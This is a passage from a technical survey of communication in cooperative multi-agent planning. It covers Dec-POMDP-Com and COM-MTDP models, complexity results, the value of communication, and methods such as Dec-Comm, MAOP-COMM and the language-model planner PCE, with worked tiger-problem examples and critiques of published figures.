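Each step has two phases. In the first, an agent receives its observation, adds it to memory, and chooses a message using its communication policy, which maps belief states to messages. In the second, it adds everyone's messages to memory and chooses an action using a separate action policy. An agent therefore chooses its message before it knows what the others are sending. Because R_Σ depends on the state, a radio call can cost more where an enemy might overhear it.

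Pynadath and Tambe assume that agents never forget anything (perfect recall), so a belief state is the list of observations and messages so far. The functions that update the memory could also represent forgetting, noise or delay. Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, remark that nobody had yet used them for this.

The other model is the Dec-POMDP-Com, the Dec-POMDP with a priced alphabet described earlier. *Optimizing Information Exchange in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2003) introduced it, along with a short-sighted approximation for problems too large to solve exactly. Their later paper on complexity concentrates on exchanges that reveal the complete state of the environment, so an agent can forget everything before the last exchange. Its action policy depends on the state revealed at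 that exchange and on what the agent has observed and received since. Its communication policy uses the same information plus the observation it has just made.

The two models differ mainly in where a step begins. Agents in a COM-MTDP observe, communicate and act, while agents in a Dec-POMDP-Com act, observe and communicate. Seuken and Zilberstein prove that the two are equivalent under perfect recall, and that both are equivalent to the Dec-POMDP without messages. One direction of the second equivalence is trivial, since a Dec-POMDP is a Dec-POMDP-Com with an empty alphabet. To prove the other direction, they turn messages into actions and observations, much as Goldman and Zilberstein do with their extra bit.

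They acknowledge that the translation makes the list of observations grow exponentially with the size of the team, because each of the n agents needs a separate observation for every combination of n − 1 incoming messages. They argue that this is harmless because the number of possible histories is still only singly exponential, which keeps the problem in NEXP. However, a solver that has to store the list may still run out of memory. With ten agents and four possible messages each, every agent would need 4⁹, or 262,144, extra observations.

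More recently, Al-Husseini and colleagues proved that the Dec-POMDP-Com, in which agents can always communicate at a cost, is also equivalent to their semi-decentralized model, in which agents can sometimes lose contact altogether.

### Which messages are worth sending

A message alphabet could contain anything, including observations, promises, orders or summaries. Goldman and Zilberstein show that no alphabet gives the team a higher expected reward than the alphabet of observations if three conditions hold: the agents' observations together identify the state, the agents communicate by exchange, and every message except the null message costs the same. Under these conditions, an agent that sends a message need only send its latest observation.

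The proof is short. After exchanging their latest observations, the agents know the state exactly. The future depends on the past only through the state, so nothing else they could send would improve their predictions. Sending less would not reduce the cost, because all messages cost the same.

The second half of the argument fails if shorter messages cost less. Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of two robots trying to meet on a grid, where each knows its own coordinates. Sending one coordinate may be almost as useful as sending both. The robots might also send only their Manhattan distance (the number of horizontal and vertical steps) from a landmark that both know. On a 16 × 16 grid, a full position takes 8 bits, one coordinate takes 4, and the distance from a corner takes 5. If each bit has a cost, the best message depends on the task.

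The first half fails if the pooled observations leave the state uncertain, as they do in the tiger problem. Suppose both agents have listened twice without communicating, one decision remains, and a single exchange is free. If they share only their latest sounds, the decision is worth 12.815, the same as if they had listened once, because their earlier sounds stay private and do not change the best joint plan. If they share all four sounds, they can open a door whenever at least three agree, and the decision is worth about 17.02. These figures come from direct calculation, not from the papers. In problems of this kind, a message should cover everything since the last exchange, or a summary of it. In the tiger problem, the number of times the agent has heard each side would be enough.

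Messages such as commitments ("I will be at the lander by step 8") or instructions cannot outperform shared observations under Goldman and Zilberstein's conditions, but they may still make planning easier in practice.

### What a price does to complexity

Pynadath and Tambe classify team problems by what the agents observe and what messages cost. Their results for priced messages fit between the two extremes:

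| What the observations reveal | No messages | Messages at a price | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone can identify the state | P-complete | P-complete | P-complete |
| Pooled, they identify the state | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even pooled, they may leave the state uncertain | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| They reveal nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

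The middle column matches the left one in every row, so the option to communicate at a cost makes planning no easier in the worst case. The general problem stays NEXP-hard because every message may cost too much to be worth sending. It stays in NEXP because a nondeterministic machine can guess the communication policies along with the action policies.

Free messages make the problem easier because full sharing is then always an optimal choice, so the planner doesn't have to decide who should know what. The proof relied on fully informed agents imitating a team that communicates less. If messages have a cost, the imitators earn the same reward for their actions but incur a higher communication cost. The planner must then decide whether agents should share, and the answer can depend on each agent's private history.

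NEXP-completeness is a worst-case result, so a particular problem with low message costs may still be easy. Pynadath and Tambe note that their results for free messages also hold wherever complete communication is the best policy. But when every message has a positive cost, complete communication is never quite the best policy, because the agents could agree that silence stands for one particular observation, which would save the cost of that message and lose no information.

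Optional sharing can also create new difficulties. Liu and colleagues describe two, which arise even when agents decide whether to communicate using only common information. In the first, an agent can share a past action that had no effect on the environment. The agent could have chosen that action to encode something it had observed, and finding the best team policy is then NP-hard. In the second, the other agents' observations do not always distinguish between two beliefs about the state, so an agent may influence the environment without the others being able to detect it. Finding even a nearly optimal policy is then PSPACE-hard. Liu and colleagues' efficient algorithms exclude both cases.

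Planning is easier when the agents have little effect on each other. Goldman and Zilberstein consider problems whose state splits into two parts, s = (s₁, s₂). The transitions are independent if how each part changes depends only on its own agent's action, and the observations are independent if each agent's observation depends only on its own part. If the pooled observations also identify the state, each agent knows its own part exactly. Two robots on separate stretches of a grid fit, as long as neither can block the other. The reward can still depend on both parts, as when the robots have to meet.

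With priced messages, deciding whether such a team can reach a given expected reward is NP-complete. Each agent's policy needs to depend only on the state revealed at the last exchange, the time of that exchange, the agent's own current part of the state, and the current time. The time of the last exchange matters because the partner may have moved further since then, but including it makes the policy table at most h times larger. A pair of policies therefore has polynomial size, and a nondeterministic machine can guess one and check its value in polynomial time. The problem is NP-hard because even a single decision by two agents with private information is NP-hard in general, and messages may cost too much to help.

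Goldman and Zilberstein claim the same result for teams that only have to reach a goal. They argue that this restriction does not reduce the number of policies. Counting policies shows that the problem is in NP, but cannot show that it is NP-hard.

### An exact solution for optional exchanges

*Optimal Communication and Control Strategies in a Cooperative Multiagent MDP Problem* (Sudhakara, Kartik and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar problem into a dynamic program that a standard solver can handle. They first circulated it in 2021 as *Optimal communication and control strategies in a multi-agent MDP problem*.

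Each of two agents has a local state xᵢ, which it observes perfectly. That state changes according to the agent's own action and its own random disturbances. The agents affect each other only through the cost c(x₁, x₂, u₁, u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are their actions. At the start of each step, each agent decides whether to ask for an exchange, and both always find out who asked. If either asks, both reveal their local states and the team incurs a communication cost ρ, which in the 2024 version may depend on those states. The agents then choose their actions.

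In the 2024 version, an exchange fails with probability p. When it fails, the team still incurs the communication cost and neither agent learns the other's state, but each knows that the exchange failed and whether the other asked for it.

The solution rests on two results. First, given the common information, the two agents' private histories are statistically independent, so an agent's own past contains no further information about its partner. Second, an agent can ignore its past local states and actions without any loss. To prove this, Sudhakara and colleagues fix the partner's strategy arbitrarily, as Mahajan does for the shared radio channel. The agent then faces a Markov decision process whose state consists of its current local state and the common information, and the best policy for such a process needs only the current state. Because this holds whatever strategy the partner uses,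 it also holds for the best pair of strategies.

Neither result applies to the tiger problem. Both agents hear the same tiger, so what one heard earlier is evidence about what the other heard.

The rest follows the coordinator method, in which an imaginary planner sees only the common information and chooses prescriptions. Since the agents can ignore their histories, the coordinator needs only a belief about the two current local states. Because of independence, this belief splits into a separate distribution for each agent, b₁ and b₂. With ten local states per agent, the coordinator tracks 20 probabilities instead of 100.

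Each step has two stages. The coordinator first picks asking rules γ₁ and γ₂, which give "ask" or "stay silent" for every local state. After any exchange, it picks action rules λ₁ and λ₂. Working backwards from the last step, and taking exchanges that never fail, the expected remaining cost after communication is

V⁺(b₁, b₂) = min over λ₁, λ₂ of [ Σ b₁(x₁) b₂(x₂) c(x₁, x₂, λ₁(x₁), λ₂(x₂)) + V(b₁′, b₂′) ],

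where b₁′ and b₂′ are the beliefs at the start of the next step and V is zero after the final step. Before communication it is

V(b₁, b₂) = min over γ₁, γ₂ of [ P(silence) · V⁺(b₁ˢ, b₂ˢ) + Σ P(exchange reveals x₁, x₂) · (ρ + V⁺(x₁, x₂)) ].

The first term applies when no agent asked, and bᵢˢ is the belief about agent i after ruling out every local state in which it would have asked. The second term applies when an exchange has removed all doubt about the local states. Since an agent's silence also gives information about its local state, the coordinator chooses the asking rules partly for the information that silence will provide.

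If exchanges can fail with probability p, the exchange term splits into two cases. When the exchange succeeds, the term is unchanged. When it fails, the team incurs the communication cost ρ and continues with beliefs based only on which agents requested the exchange. The 2021 preprint omits these requests from the belief update, although it treats them as common information, and the 2024 version includes them.

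The 2024 paper also lets p and ρ vary with a channel state that both agents can see but not control. Teams can also constrain their communication by setting a minimum or maximum time between attempts or by capping the total number of attempts. The coordinator must then track the time since the last attempt and the number made so far. Once no attempts remain, the only asking rule it can choose is to stay silent.

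### What the team gained by choosing when to communicate

The preprint tests the method on two defenders, each guarding one site. A safe site comes under attack with probability 0.3 per step, and defending an attacked site makes it safe with probability 0.6. A site that nobody defends stays under attack. The team pays 20 at each step when at least one site is under attack, and another 150 if both defenders act at once, so they need to avoid defending at the same time. Both sites start out safe, and the discount factor is 0.95. These are the expected total costs, including communication:

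| Price of an exchange | Best strategy | Never communicating | Always communicating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.86 | 120.42 | 105.86 |
| 1 | 108.45 | 120.42 | 116.12 |
| 2 | 111.05 | 120.42 | 126.37 |
| 4 | 116.24 | 120.42 | 146.89 |
| 8 | 120.42 | 120.42 | 187.96 |

Free communication saves the team 14.56, or about 12%. At a communication cost of 2, defenders who communicate at every step already do worse than if they never communicated. The best strategy still does better than never communicating at a cost of 4, but at a cost of 8 the defenders no longer communicate.

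The table also shows how often the defenders communicate, because a strategy's total cost rises with the price in proportion to its expected number of exchanges, with later ones discounted. The cost rises by about 10.26 per unit of price when they always communicate, but by only about 2.6 under the best strategy, at least up to a price of 4. Extending this trend back to a price of zero gives 105.86, the cost with full information, so the defenders can coordinate as well as a fully informed team with a quarter of the exchanges. Extending it forward, the strategy would cost as much as silence at a price of about 5.6, so the switch to silence must come between 5.6 and 8.

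With a discount of 0.95 per step, an exchange at every step should add 20 times the cost of one exchange, but the figure is 10.26. The solver treats communicating and acting as separate steps, and the discount seems to apply twice per full step, since 1 / (1 − 0.95²) is 10.26. This doesn't affect the comparison between columns, but the defenders' planning gives the future less weight than the stated discount suggests.

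In a second test, with a discount factor of 0.99, one site is attacked often and recovers easily, while the other is attacked rarely and recovers with more difficulty. Never communicating costs 538.13. The best strategy costs 452.18 when a message exchange is priced at 0, 479.64 at 4, 504.26 at 8 and 537.86 at 16. At 32, the best strategy is never to communicate. Here the team cuts back gradually, from about 6.9 discounted exchanges at low prices to an average of about 4.2 between prices of 8 and 16. One of the entries for a price of 0 must be slightly wrong, because always communicating is listed at 452.87 and no strategy can do better than sharing everything for free. The difference of 0.69 is far larger than the stated solver error of 0.001.

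In the 2024 paper, each defender has two ways to defend, and a penalty applies only if both defenders choose the same one. The paper plots the costs instead of tabulating them. It sets the failure probability to zero, so neither version tests the method on a lossy channel.

The main limit is still the number of action rules, which grows exponentially with the number of local states. With three actions and ten local states, each agent has 59,049 possible rules. Together, two agents have about 3.5 billion pairs of rules, and a simple solver goes through all of them repeatedly. Sudhakara and colleagues suggest using constraint optimization to search the rules, or requiring both agents to follow the same rule.

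*Coordinated Communication and Inventory Optimization in Multi-Retailer Supply Chains* (2025) applies the same approach to shops that can pay to share stock information. In its best policy, the shops communicate only when demand changes sharply or uncertainty is high. Communication makes up 1.2 of a total cost of 12.8, and the shops meet 96.5% of demand from stock.

### What silence is worth in the tiger problem

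The tiger decision is small enough to solve completely by hand. Both agents have listened once, one decision remains, and an exchange costs c. As in Sudhakara and colleagues' model, either agent can trigger the exchange, and each sees whether the other asked for it. This calculation does not appear in any of the papers.

If the agents always exchange, they get the full value of shared information minus the price, 12.815 − c.

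They can do better if each asks only after hearing the tiger on the left. If neither asks, each knows that the other heard it on the right, and they open the left-hand door together. This happens with probability 0.3725. The agents are as well informed as before, but c is deducted only 62.75% of the time, so the decision is worth 12.815 − 0.6275c.

A cheaper rule lets only agent 1 ask, again after hearing left. Half the time it does, and the two share everything. The other half, its silence tells agent 2 that it heard right. That has the same effect as a one-way message, so they open the left-hand door together, which is worth 9.5. The total is

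0.5 × 12.815 + 0.5 × 9.5 − 0.5c = 11.1575 − 0.5c.

| Price c | Always exchange | Either asks on hearing left | Only agent 1 asks, on hearing left | Never exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.815 | 12.815 | 11.158 | −2 |
| 5 | 7.815 | 9.678 | 8.658 | −2 |
| 13 | −0.185 | 4.658 | 4.658 | −2 |
| 20 | −7.185 | 0.265 | 1.158 | −2 |
| 30 | −17.185 | −6.010 | −3.843 | −2 |

Letting either agent ask on hearing left is the best rule up to an exchange cost of 13, though always exchanging ties with it when exchanges are free. From 13 to about 26.3, it is better for only agent 1 to ask. Above that, the team should listen again instead of exchanging. No other asking rule does better at any cost. Each agent can ask always, never, on left or on right, and the remaining combinations either mirror the rules above or trigger more exchanges without adding information.

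This gain requires an agent to decide whether to communicate based on what it has just heard. *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (2026), which studies systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, focuses on open-loop communication, where agents make that decision without using their observations. It then extends its approach to strategies that do use them. Liu and colleagues' restriction to common information has the same effect as open-loop communication here, because the agents have no common observations yet. Under either restriction, the team could only exchange always or never, and would stop exchanging at a price of 14.815. At that price the decision would be worth −2, compared with 3.75 if agent 1 could ask when it hears left.

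The result also depends on the agents seeing each other's requests. If each agent asks only when it hears left, whether it asks reveals what it heard, so the exchange adds nothing. Even if every exchange failed, the decision would still be worth 12.815 − 0.6275c, as long as the requests got through. If only agent 1 asks, a failed exchange lowers the value because agent 1 doesn't learn what agent 2 heard. With failure probability p, the value is 11.1575 − 1.6575p − 0.5c. A real radio link that loses messages may well lose requests too, and an agent could then mistake a lost request for silence.

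The best policy also depends on how the team pays. Suppose each agent pays c for every message it sends, instead of the team paying for exchanges. Each agent could send a message only after hearing left, so that silence means right. They would send one message between them on average, and the decision would be worth 12.815 − c. If only agent 1 sent messages, using the same rule, the value would be 9.5 − 0.5c. As c rises, the team should therefore switch from two senders to one at 6.63 and stop communicating at 23. The corresponding prices with exchanges are higher, at 13 and 26.3, because one payment covers information in both directions.

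## Deciding when a message is worth its cost: approximate methods

An exact planner has to choose communication rules and action rules together, and the number of rules quickly becomes too large to search. Most practical methods instead have each agent estimate, as it goes along, whether sending a message now is worth the communication cost. The agent does this by estimating the value of communication, which is the expected reward after an exchange, minus the expected reward without one, minus the communication cost.

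For two agents, Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, write this as

VoC = Σ P(sⱼ) · [ V*(sᵢ, sⱼ) − c − V(sᵢ, sⱼ) ].

Agent i knows its own state sᵢ, and the sum is over every state sⱼ its partner might be in. V is the expected reward if the agents keep their current plan, V* is the expected reward if they learn each other's states and replan, and c is the communication cost.

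Both V and V* depend on which messages the agents will send later, and the agents will decide that by applying the same formula. A usable method has to avoid this circularity by assuming something about the partner and the future.

### The myopic rule

The simplest assumption is that the current step is the agents' last chance to exchange information. Becker and colleagues study this assumption for agents that see their own states exactly and do not influence each other's states, although the team's reward depends on all of them. An exchange reveals the full state to every agent. Between exchanges, the agents follow the plan that would be best if they could never communicate again. At every step, each agent computes the value of communication (VoC) and starts an exchange if it is positive. The agents then make a new plan from the state they have just learned. Computing VoC once takes time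 polynomial in the number of local states but exponential in the number of agents.

This rule goes wrong in two ways. First, each agent assumes its partner will never start an exchange. Suppose agent 1 is equally likely to collect an item of type A or type B, and agent 2 then has to pick a site. The team earns 12 if the site matches the item and 2 otherwise. The current plan sends agent 2 to the site that matches A. If agent 1 finds a B, it values an exchange at 10 − c, where c is the cost of the exchange. Agent 2 doesn't know what agent 1 found, so it values an exchange at 5 − c. If c is below 5, agent 2 always starts an exchange, even though agent 1 would have started one when it mattered. As a result, the team can do better when messages cost more. When c is 4.9, it earns 12 − 4.9 = 7.1. When c is 5, agent 2 stops asking, agent 1 starts an exchange half the time, and the team earns 9.5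 on average.

To correct this, Becker and colleagues put the weighted gains for all combinations of states in a table, with agent 1's states as rows and agent 2's as columns. An agent's communication rule selects some of its rows or columns, and the value of a pair of rules is the sum of the selected entries, each counted once. In their example, agent 1 selects a row that adds up to 2, and agent 2 selects a column that adds up to 1. Both include the same entry of 4, so together the two rules are worth −1. Never communicating would be worth 0, and letting only agent 1 communicate would be worth 2. Finding the best pair of rules takes exponential time, but a hill-climbing search can find, in polynomial time, a pair that neither agent can improve alone.

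The second error comes from ignoring future exchanges. An agent may communicate as soon as VoC is positive, even when waiting a step would let one exchange replace two. Its plan may also avoid situations that are valuable only if the agents can coordinate closely later. Comparing the current VoC with its expected value one step later reduces premature communication. The full method, Model-Lookahead, combines this comparison with the table and looks several steps ahead.

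Becker and colleagues tested it on two simulated Mars rovers with six time steps and limited batteries. A lookahead of two steps earned clearly more reward than the basic rule, and the reward fell smoothly as the communication cost rose. The basic rule took about 11 seconds to plan, and the table added about 50% to that time. In a second test, two satellites scanned four sites over eight steps, with a bonus of 20 if both scanned the second site at step five. Under the basic rule, the first satellite communicated too often after its first scan, because how useful an exchange was depended mainly on whether the other satellite had finished. Model-Lookahead did better at every communication cost except zero and those too high for any exchange to be worthwhile.

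The corrections still leave out part of what silence can do, as the tiger problem shows. Both agents hear the same tiger, so the problem falls outside the paper's setting, and the calculation here is not from the paper. In the single decision after one round of listening, an exchange raises the expected reward from −2 to 12.815, whatever an agent has heard, so VoC is 14.815 − c. Both agents ask for an exchange if c is below 14.815, and neither does if c is above it.

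The table doesn't improve on this, because agents who stay silent still follow the old plan and listen. In the exact solution, an agent can treat its partner's silence as evidence and open a door. At a message cost of 13, the exact solution earns 4.658 and the myopic rule earns −0.185. At a cost of 20, they earn 1.158 and −2.

### Sending only what would change the joint action

*Reasoning About Joint Beliefs for Execution-Time Communication Decisions* (Roth, Simmons and Veloso, 2005) presents Dec-Comm, which evaluates actions under the opposite assumption, that all communication will be free from the next step on. Dec-Comm also works for general Dec-POMDPs, where even the pooled observations may leave the state uncertain.

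Before the run, a planner solves the problem as if the agents always shared everything, which gives a value Q(b, a) for every joint belief and joint action. During the run, each agent goes through the same steps:

1. It keeps a list of all the joint observation histories that could have occurred, given only what every agent knows. Each has a probability and a joint belief.
2. It finds the joint action with the highest average Q over the list. All the agents have the same list, so they all find the same action.
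3. On a private copy, it deletes every history that conflicts with its own observations, and then finds the best joint action again.
4. If the action has changed, and the expected gain exceeds the price of a message, it broadcasts its observations. Everyone then deletes the conflicting histories from the shared list.
5. It carries out its part of the joint action and extends the list with every observation the agents might make next.

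In the tiger decision, the list has four entries after one round of listening. Averaged over all four, opening either door together is worth −15 and listening −2, so the agents would listen. An agent that heard the tiger on the left deletes two entries, and opening the right-hand door together is now worth 9.5. This is 11.5 more than listening, so the agent sends its observation if the communication cost is below 11.5.

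Its partner reasons the same way. If both decide at the same moment and each message costs 10, the team earns 12.815 − 20 = −7.185, which is worse than silence. A single sender that speaks up only after hearing left would earn 4.5. (These sums, again, are not from the papers.)

*Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams* (Roth, 2007), a thesis that develops the method further, describes the flaw as one Dec-Comm shares with the myopic rule, since agents under both ignore the chance that their teammates will communicate. This can also make agents communicate too little. In the thesis's version of the tiger problem, each sound is correct with probability 0.7, and a fully informed team waits for two consistent sounds before opening a door. After one round of listening, the two agents may have heard matching sounds, but neither sound alone changes the joint action,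 so neither agent sends anything.

Dec-Comm rules out mismatched actions because agents never act on observations they haven't shared. This is valuable when a mismatch carries a penalty of 100, but it can waste good private evidence. After two rounds of listening, agents that act on their own evidence can earn about 9.19 without sending messages. If the penalty for communicating is too high to justify a message, Dec-Comm agents can only choose the action that is best for the whole list, which is to listen, for a reward of −2. Roth contrasts this with BaGA-Comm, a method by Emery-Montemerlo that lets agents act on private evidence and accepts an occasional mismatch. Its agents group similar histories into clusters and send only a cluster's number.

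The list of histories grows exponentially while nobody communicates, so one version of Dec-Comm limits memory by keeping a random sample of joint beliefs, called particles. *What to Communicate?* (Roth, Simmons and Veloso, 2006) shortens the messages by letting an agent send selected observations instead of its whole history. The agent picks them greedily, looking for those that best show why the team should change its action.

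### Separate tasks between exchanges

The problem also becomes simpler if the agents work separately until they next communicate. Goldman and Zilberstein (2008), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, formalize this as a Dec-SMDP-Com, a decentralized semi-Markov decision process with direct communication, where "semi-Markov" means that one choice can cover several time steps. As in the myopic model, the agents do not affect each other's states, and an exchange reveals the full state.

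After an exchange, the planner gives each agent a local policy to follow until any agent communicates. Then all the agents know the state again, and the planner assigns new policies. Since every assignment starts from a known state, choosing the policies is an ordinary Markov decision process with a central controller.

The general algorithm is limited by the number of local policies, which grows doubly exponentially with the horizon T. For two agents trying to meet on a grid of 100 squares, the algorithm might have to add 36^(100^(T−1)) nodes to its search in one iteration.

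The problem becomes polynomial if the designer supplies a list of local goals, such as squares to reach. The planner then only has to choose a goal for each agent and a number of steps k until the next exchange:

V(s, t) = max over g₁, g₂, k of [ R(s, g₁, g₂, k) − c + Σ P(s′ | s, g₁, g₂, k) · V(s′, t + k) ].

Here R is the expected reward over the k steps while the agents head for goals g₁ and g₂, and s′ is the state they find when they communicate. An agent may not have reached its goal by then. Because the planner fixes k in advance, an agent can't communicate early when something goes wrong, and its partner can't infer anything from its silence.

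Goldman and Zilberstein tested this on a factory in which one machine makes two types of cereal box and the other makes the cereal to match. Each attempt may fail. The team gains 1 per finished product, and each machine costs 1 per step to run. With ten steps and 1,000 runs per setting, the average totals were:

| Success rates of the machines | Free exchange every step | Price 1, exchange every step | Price 1, planned exchanges | Price 10, exchange every step | Price 10, planned exchanges |
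|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | −17.01 | −26.99 | −19.58 | −117.00 | −17.26 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | −17.00 | −26.99 | −25.29 | −117.03 | −87.27 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | −11.00 | −21.00 | −17.91 | −110.96 | −81.80 |

Planning the exchanges beats constant communication throughout this table, though constant communication was slightly better in two of the three settings at a communication cost of 0.1. But some of the planned results can't be optimal, even for the given goals. Running both machines for ten steps costs 20, so a team that communicated once at a communication cost of 10 would lose at most 30. Losses of 87 and 82 imply about seven exchanges. In the first row, the team also does better at a communication cost of 10 than at 1, although the same plan would lose less at the lower cost.

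For cases where the designer supplies the local behaviour as well, the paper describes a greedy rule. The agents find the best time for a single exchange, as if it were the last, and repeat the calculation after each one. In the test, two agents on a 10 × 10 grid head for the midpoint between them and choose a new midpoint whenever they communicate. When moves succeed with probability 0.4, an exchange costs 1 and the agents are 5 squares apart, they wait until step 4 to communicate. At a price of 10 they wait until step 9. These are the averages over 1,000 runs when moves succeed with probability 0.2:

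| Communication | Reported total | Exchanges per run |
|---|---|---|
| Free, at every step | −62.87 | 31.4 |
| Greedy rule, price 0.1 | −63.76 | 21.1 |
| Greedy rule, price 1 | −63.84 | 6.7 |
| Greedy rule, price 10 | −68.95 | 0.4 |

The reported total without communication, −104.93, probably exaggerates the value of even a few messages. It matches a calculation for agents that each start nine moves from the meeting point, but the simulated agents seem to have started closer together. From nine moves away, even agents that always knew each other's position would need 45 steps on average, for a total of −90. The totals also appear to omit the price of the messages. If they included it, at a price of 1, subtracting 6.7 for messages would leave a travel cost of 57.1, less than that of a team with constant free communication. The table is therefore better evidence of how often the agents communicate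 than of how much they gain from it.

### Communicating when something unexpected happens

*Multi-Agent Online Planning with Communication*, by Wu, Zilberstein and Chen, presents MAOP-COMM, a planner in which agents decide when to communicate without using the value of communication. They communicate when an observation suggests that their shared view of the situation is wrong.

Every agent keeps the same pool of possible joint histories, and all use the same random seed so that the pools stay identical. At each step, they extend the pool with every possible joint observation, then search for a joint policy that bases each agent's action on its own history. The search improves one agent's part of the policy at a time with a linear program. Unlike Dec-Comm agents, these agents can therefore act on private observations without sharing them. To estimate future rewards, the planner looks one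 step ahead and assumes that every agent will see the state after that.

To keep the pool small, the agents merge histories of the same agent that lead to the same next action. Two merged histories might have called for different actions later, so errors build up. An agent checks for these errors by comparing each new observation with the pool. If the observation's probability under the pool is below a threshold ε, whatever the other agents might have observed, the agent asks to exchange histories. If the channel is busy or down, it keeps acting and communicates when it can. The exchange replaces the pool with the one true joint history.

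Wu and colleagues compared this with Dec-Comm, using the version with 100 particles. The exact version ran out of memory, since after ten silent steps two agents with five observations each have about 95 trillion possible joint histories. With ε = 0.01, the average rewards over 20 runs of 100 steps were as follows, with the share of steps that included communication in brackets:

| Problem | Same planner, no messages | Dec-Comm | MAOP-COMM | Exchange every step |
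|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting on a 3 × 3 grid | 15.3 | 14.9 (78%) | 17.1 (12%) | 24.7 |
| Box Pushing | −16.0 | 296.5 (60%) | 442.0 (12%) | 880.5 |
| Soccer, 2 × 3 grid | 1,157.8 | 1,441.6 (31%) | 1,933.9 (15%) | 1,933.6 |
| Soccer, 3 × 3 grid | 803.6 | 1,044.4 (71%) | 1,679.5 (27%) | 1,808.2 |

On the large soccer problem, which has 16,131 states, MAOP-COMM needed about 2.5 seconds per step and Dec-Comm needed 9.5. Dec-Comm scored higher on shorter Box Pushing runs, with 85.2 against 67.5 at horizon 10 and 136.8 against 99.3 at horizon 20. None of these tests deducted reward for sending messages, so the results show how much the agents gained from communicating but not whether the gain would have outweighed such a deduction.

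How unlikely an observation is doesn't reliably show whether it is useful to share. In the tiger problem, when both agents listen, any sound one agent hears has a joint probability of at least 0.1275 with some sound its partner might hear. So at the threshold used in the experiments, the agents would never communicate, even though an exchange before the final decision is worth 14.815.

An agent can also request information when it needs it, in exchange for a small penalty. In *Exploiting Sparse Interactions for Optimizing Communication in Dec-MDPs*, Melo, Spaan and Witwicki have each robot solve a single-agent POMDP in which it can query its partner's position for a penalty of 0.1. Each robot assumes that its partner acts as if the partner could see everything. This suits robots that get in each other's way in only a few places, such as a doorway. On the first test map, robots that chose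 when to ask earned 5.13 over 100 trials, against 1.96 for asking at every step and −1.83 for never asking. On a large map where the robots rarely met, never asking did just as well.

### Sending a suggestion instead of an observation

Agents can also reduce communication by sending less information in each message. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2024) has each agent send only the joint action it would choose based on its own evidence. The receiver keeps a list of beliefs the sender might hold and deletes those that would have led to a different suggestion. It multiplies the remaining beliefs with its own, rescales the result, and looks up the best action in a policy for a fully informed team.

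In the tiger problem, a suggested action is as informative as an observation after one round of listening. With one decision left, an agent suggests the right-hand door if it heard the tiger on the left and the left-hand door otherwise. But after three rounds, an agent that heard the tiger on the left three times and one that heard it there twice both suggest the right-hand door, so the partner can't tell how strong the evidence is.

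Asmar and Kochenderfer ran 2,000 simulations per problem, with a discount factor of 0.9. On Dec-Tiger, agents that shared suggestions earned 58.5, against 59.5 with full sharing. When one agent controlled both using only its own observations, the team earned 34.3. The best published result without communication was 13.5. In a Mars rover problem with random starting states, suggestions carried too little information, and agents that shared them earned 19.8, against 23.9 with full sharing. The gap disappeared when each agent also indicated which linear piece of its value function had produced the suggestion.

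These messages are free and always arrive, so the method determines what to send but not when. An agent could apply any of the earlier timing rules to suggestions, but nobody has yet shown how well the combination works.

### Language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents often coordinate through long conversations. In *From Assumptions to Actions*, by Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), an agent either takes a physical action or sends a message at each step, so every message takes the place of a physical action. Its partner receives the message one step later.

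Their system, PCE, plans in three stages. A language model first reasons about the available actions. It then picks out the assumptions in that reasoning, such as "the food is in the living room", and arranges them in a tree of true-or-false branches up to three levels deep. Each path through the tree ends in a physical action or a message. Finally, the model estimates how likely each path is and how much its action would help if the assumptions were true. The score is

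likelihood × gain − λ × cost,

where the cost depends on the distance to walk or the length of the message, and λ sets how much cost matters. The agent takes the action with the highest-scoring path.

This resembles the value of communication but leaves out the comparison with staying silent. It also scores each path separately. Suppose one action suits two scenarios with probability 0.3 each, while another suits a single scenario with probability 0.4. If gains and costs are equal, the agent picks the second, although the first is more likely to help.

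The tests used two sets of simulated household tasks. In C-WAH, two agents complete a handful of goals as fast as they can, and in TDW-MAT they have 3,000 steps to deliver ten objects. With GPT-4o mini as the language model, PCE compared with four earlier systems as follows:

| System | C-WAH: steps needed | C-WAH: messages | TDW-MAT: objects delivered | TDW-MAT: messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCE | 42.8 | 1.7 | 87.5% | 3.6 |
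| REVECA | 46.8 | 6.0 | 81.3% | 43.8 |
| CoELA | 60.4 | 9.9 | 62.5% | 13.3 |
| CaPo | 60.8 | 8.7 | 73.3% | 70.8 |
| CoTS | 64.0 | 10.2 | 75.0% | 108.9 |

PCE also came first with two other models, Gemma3:4B and GPT-OSS:20B. All three models are weak by late-2026 standards, and stronger ones may need less help deciding when to communicate. Sending fewer messages wasn't enough by itself, since agents without the tree of assumptions sent only 0.26 messages per C-WAH task but needed 46.8 steps. PCE didn't always save computation either. On TDW-MAT, it used about 198,000 tokens per run, compared with about 113,000 for CoELA. In a study, twelve people who worked with the agents rated PCE above versions that never sent messages or sent one before every action.

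### What the approximations no longer guarantee

The exact dynamic program for optional exchanges finds an optimal pair of strategies, but the approximate methods have much weaker guarantees. Model-Lookahead can miss the best policy even if it looks ahead to the end of the problem, because it plans actions as if the agents will never communicate again. Dec-Comm keeps the agents' actions coordinated but has no bound on the reward they lose by ignoring private evidence.

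Goldman and Zilberstein's polynomial-time algorithm finds the best plan for the goals it is given. They prove that if the agents can interfere with each other, the plan loses at most 2TΔ, where Δ is the largest extra cost that one agent's choice of goal can impose on the other. The bound doesn't cover reward lost because the designer left out a useful goal. Wu and colleagues prove that merging histories is harmless if the agents' policies are optimal, but their planner only approximates those policies. Asmar and Kochenderfer leave performance bounds for future work. PCE depends on a language model's estimates of probability and gain, which could be wrong by any amount.

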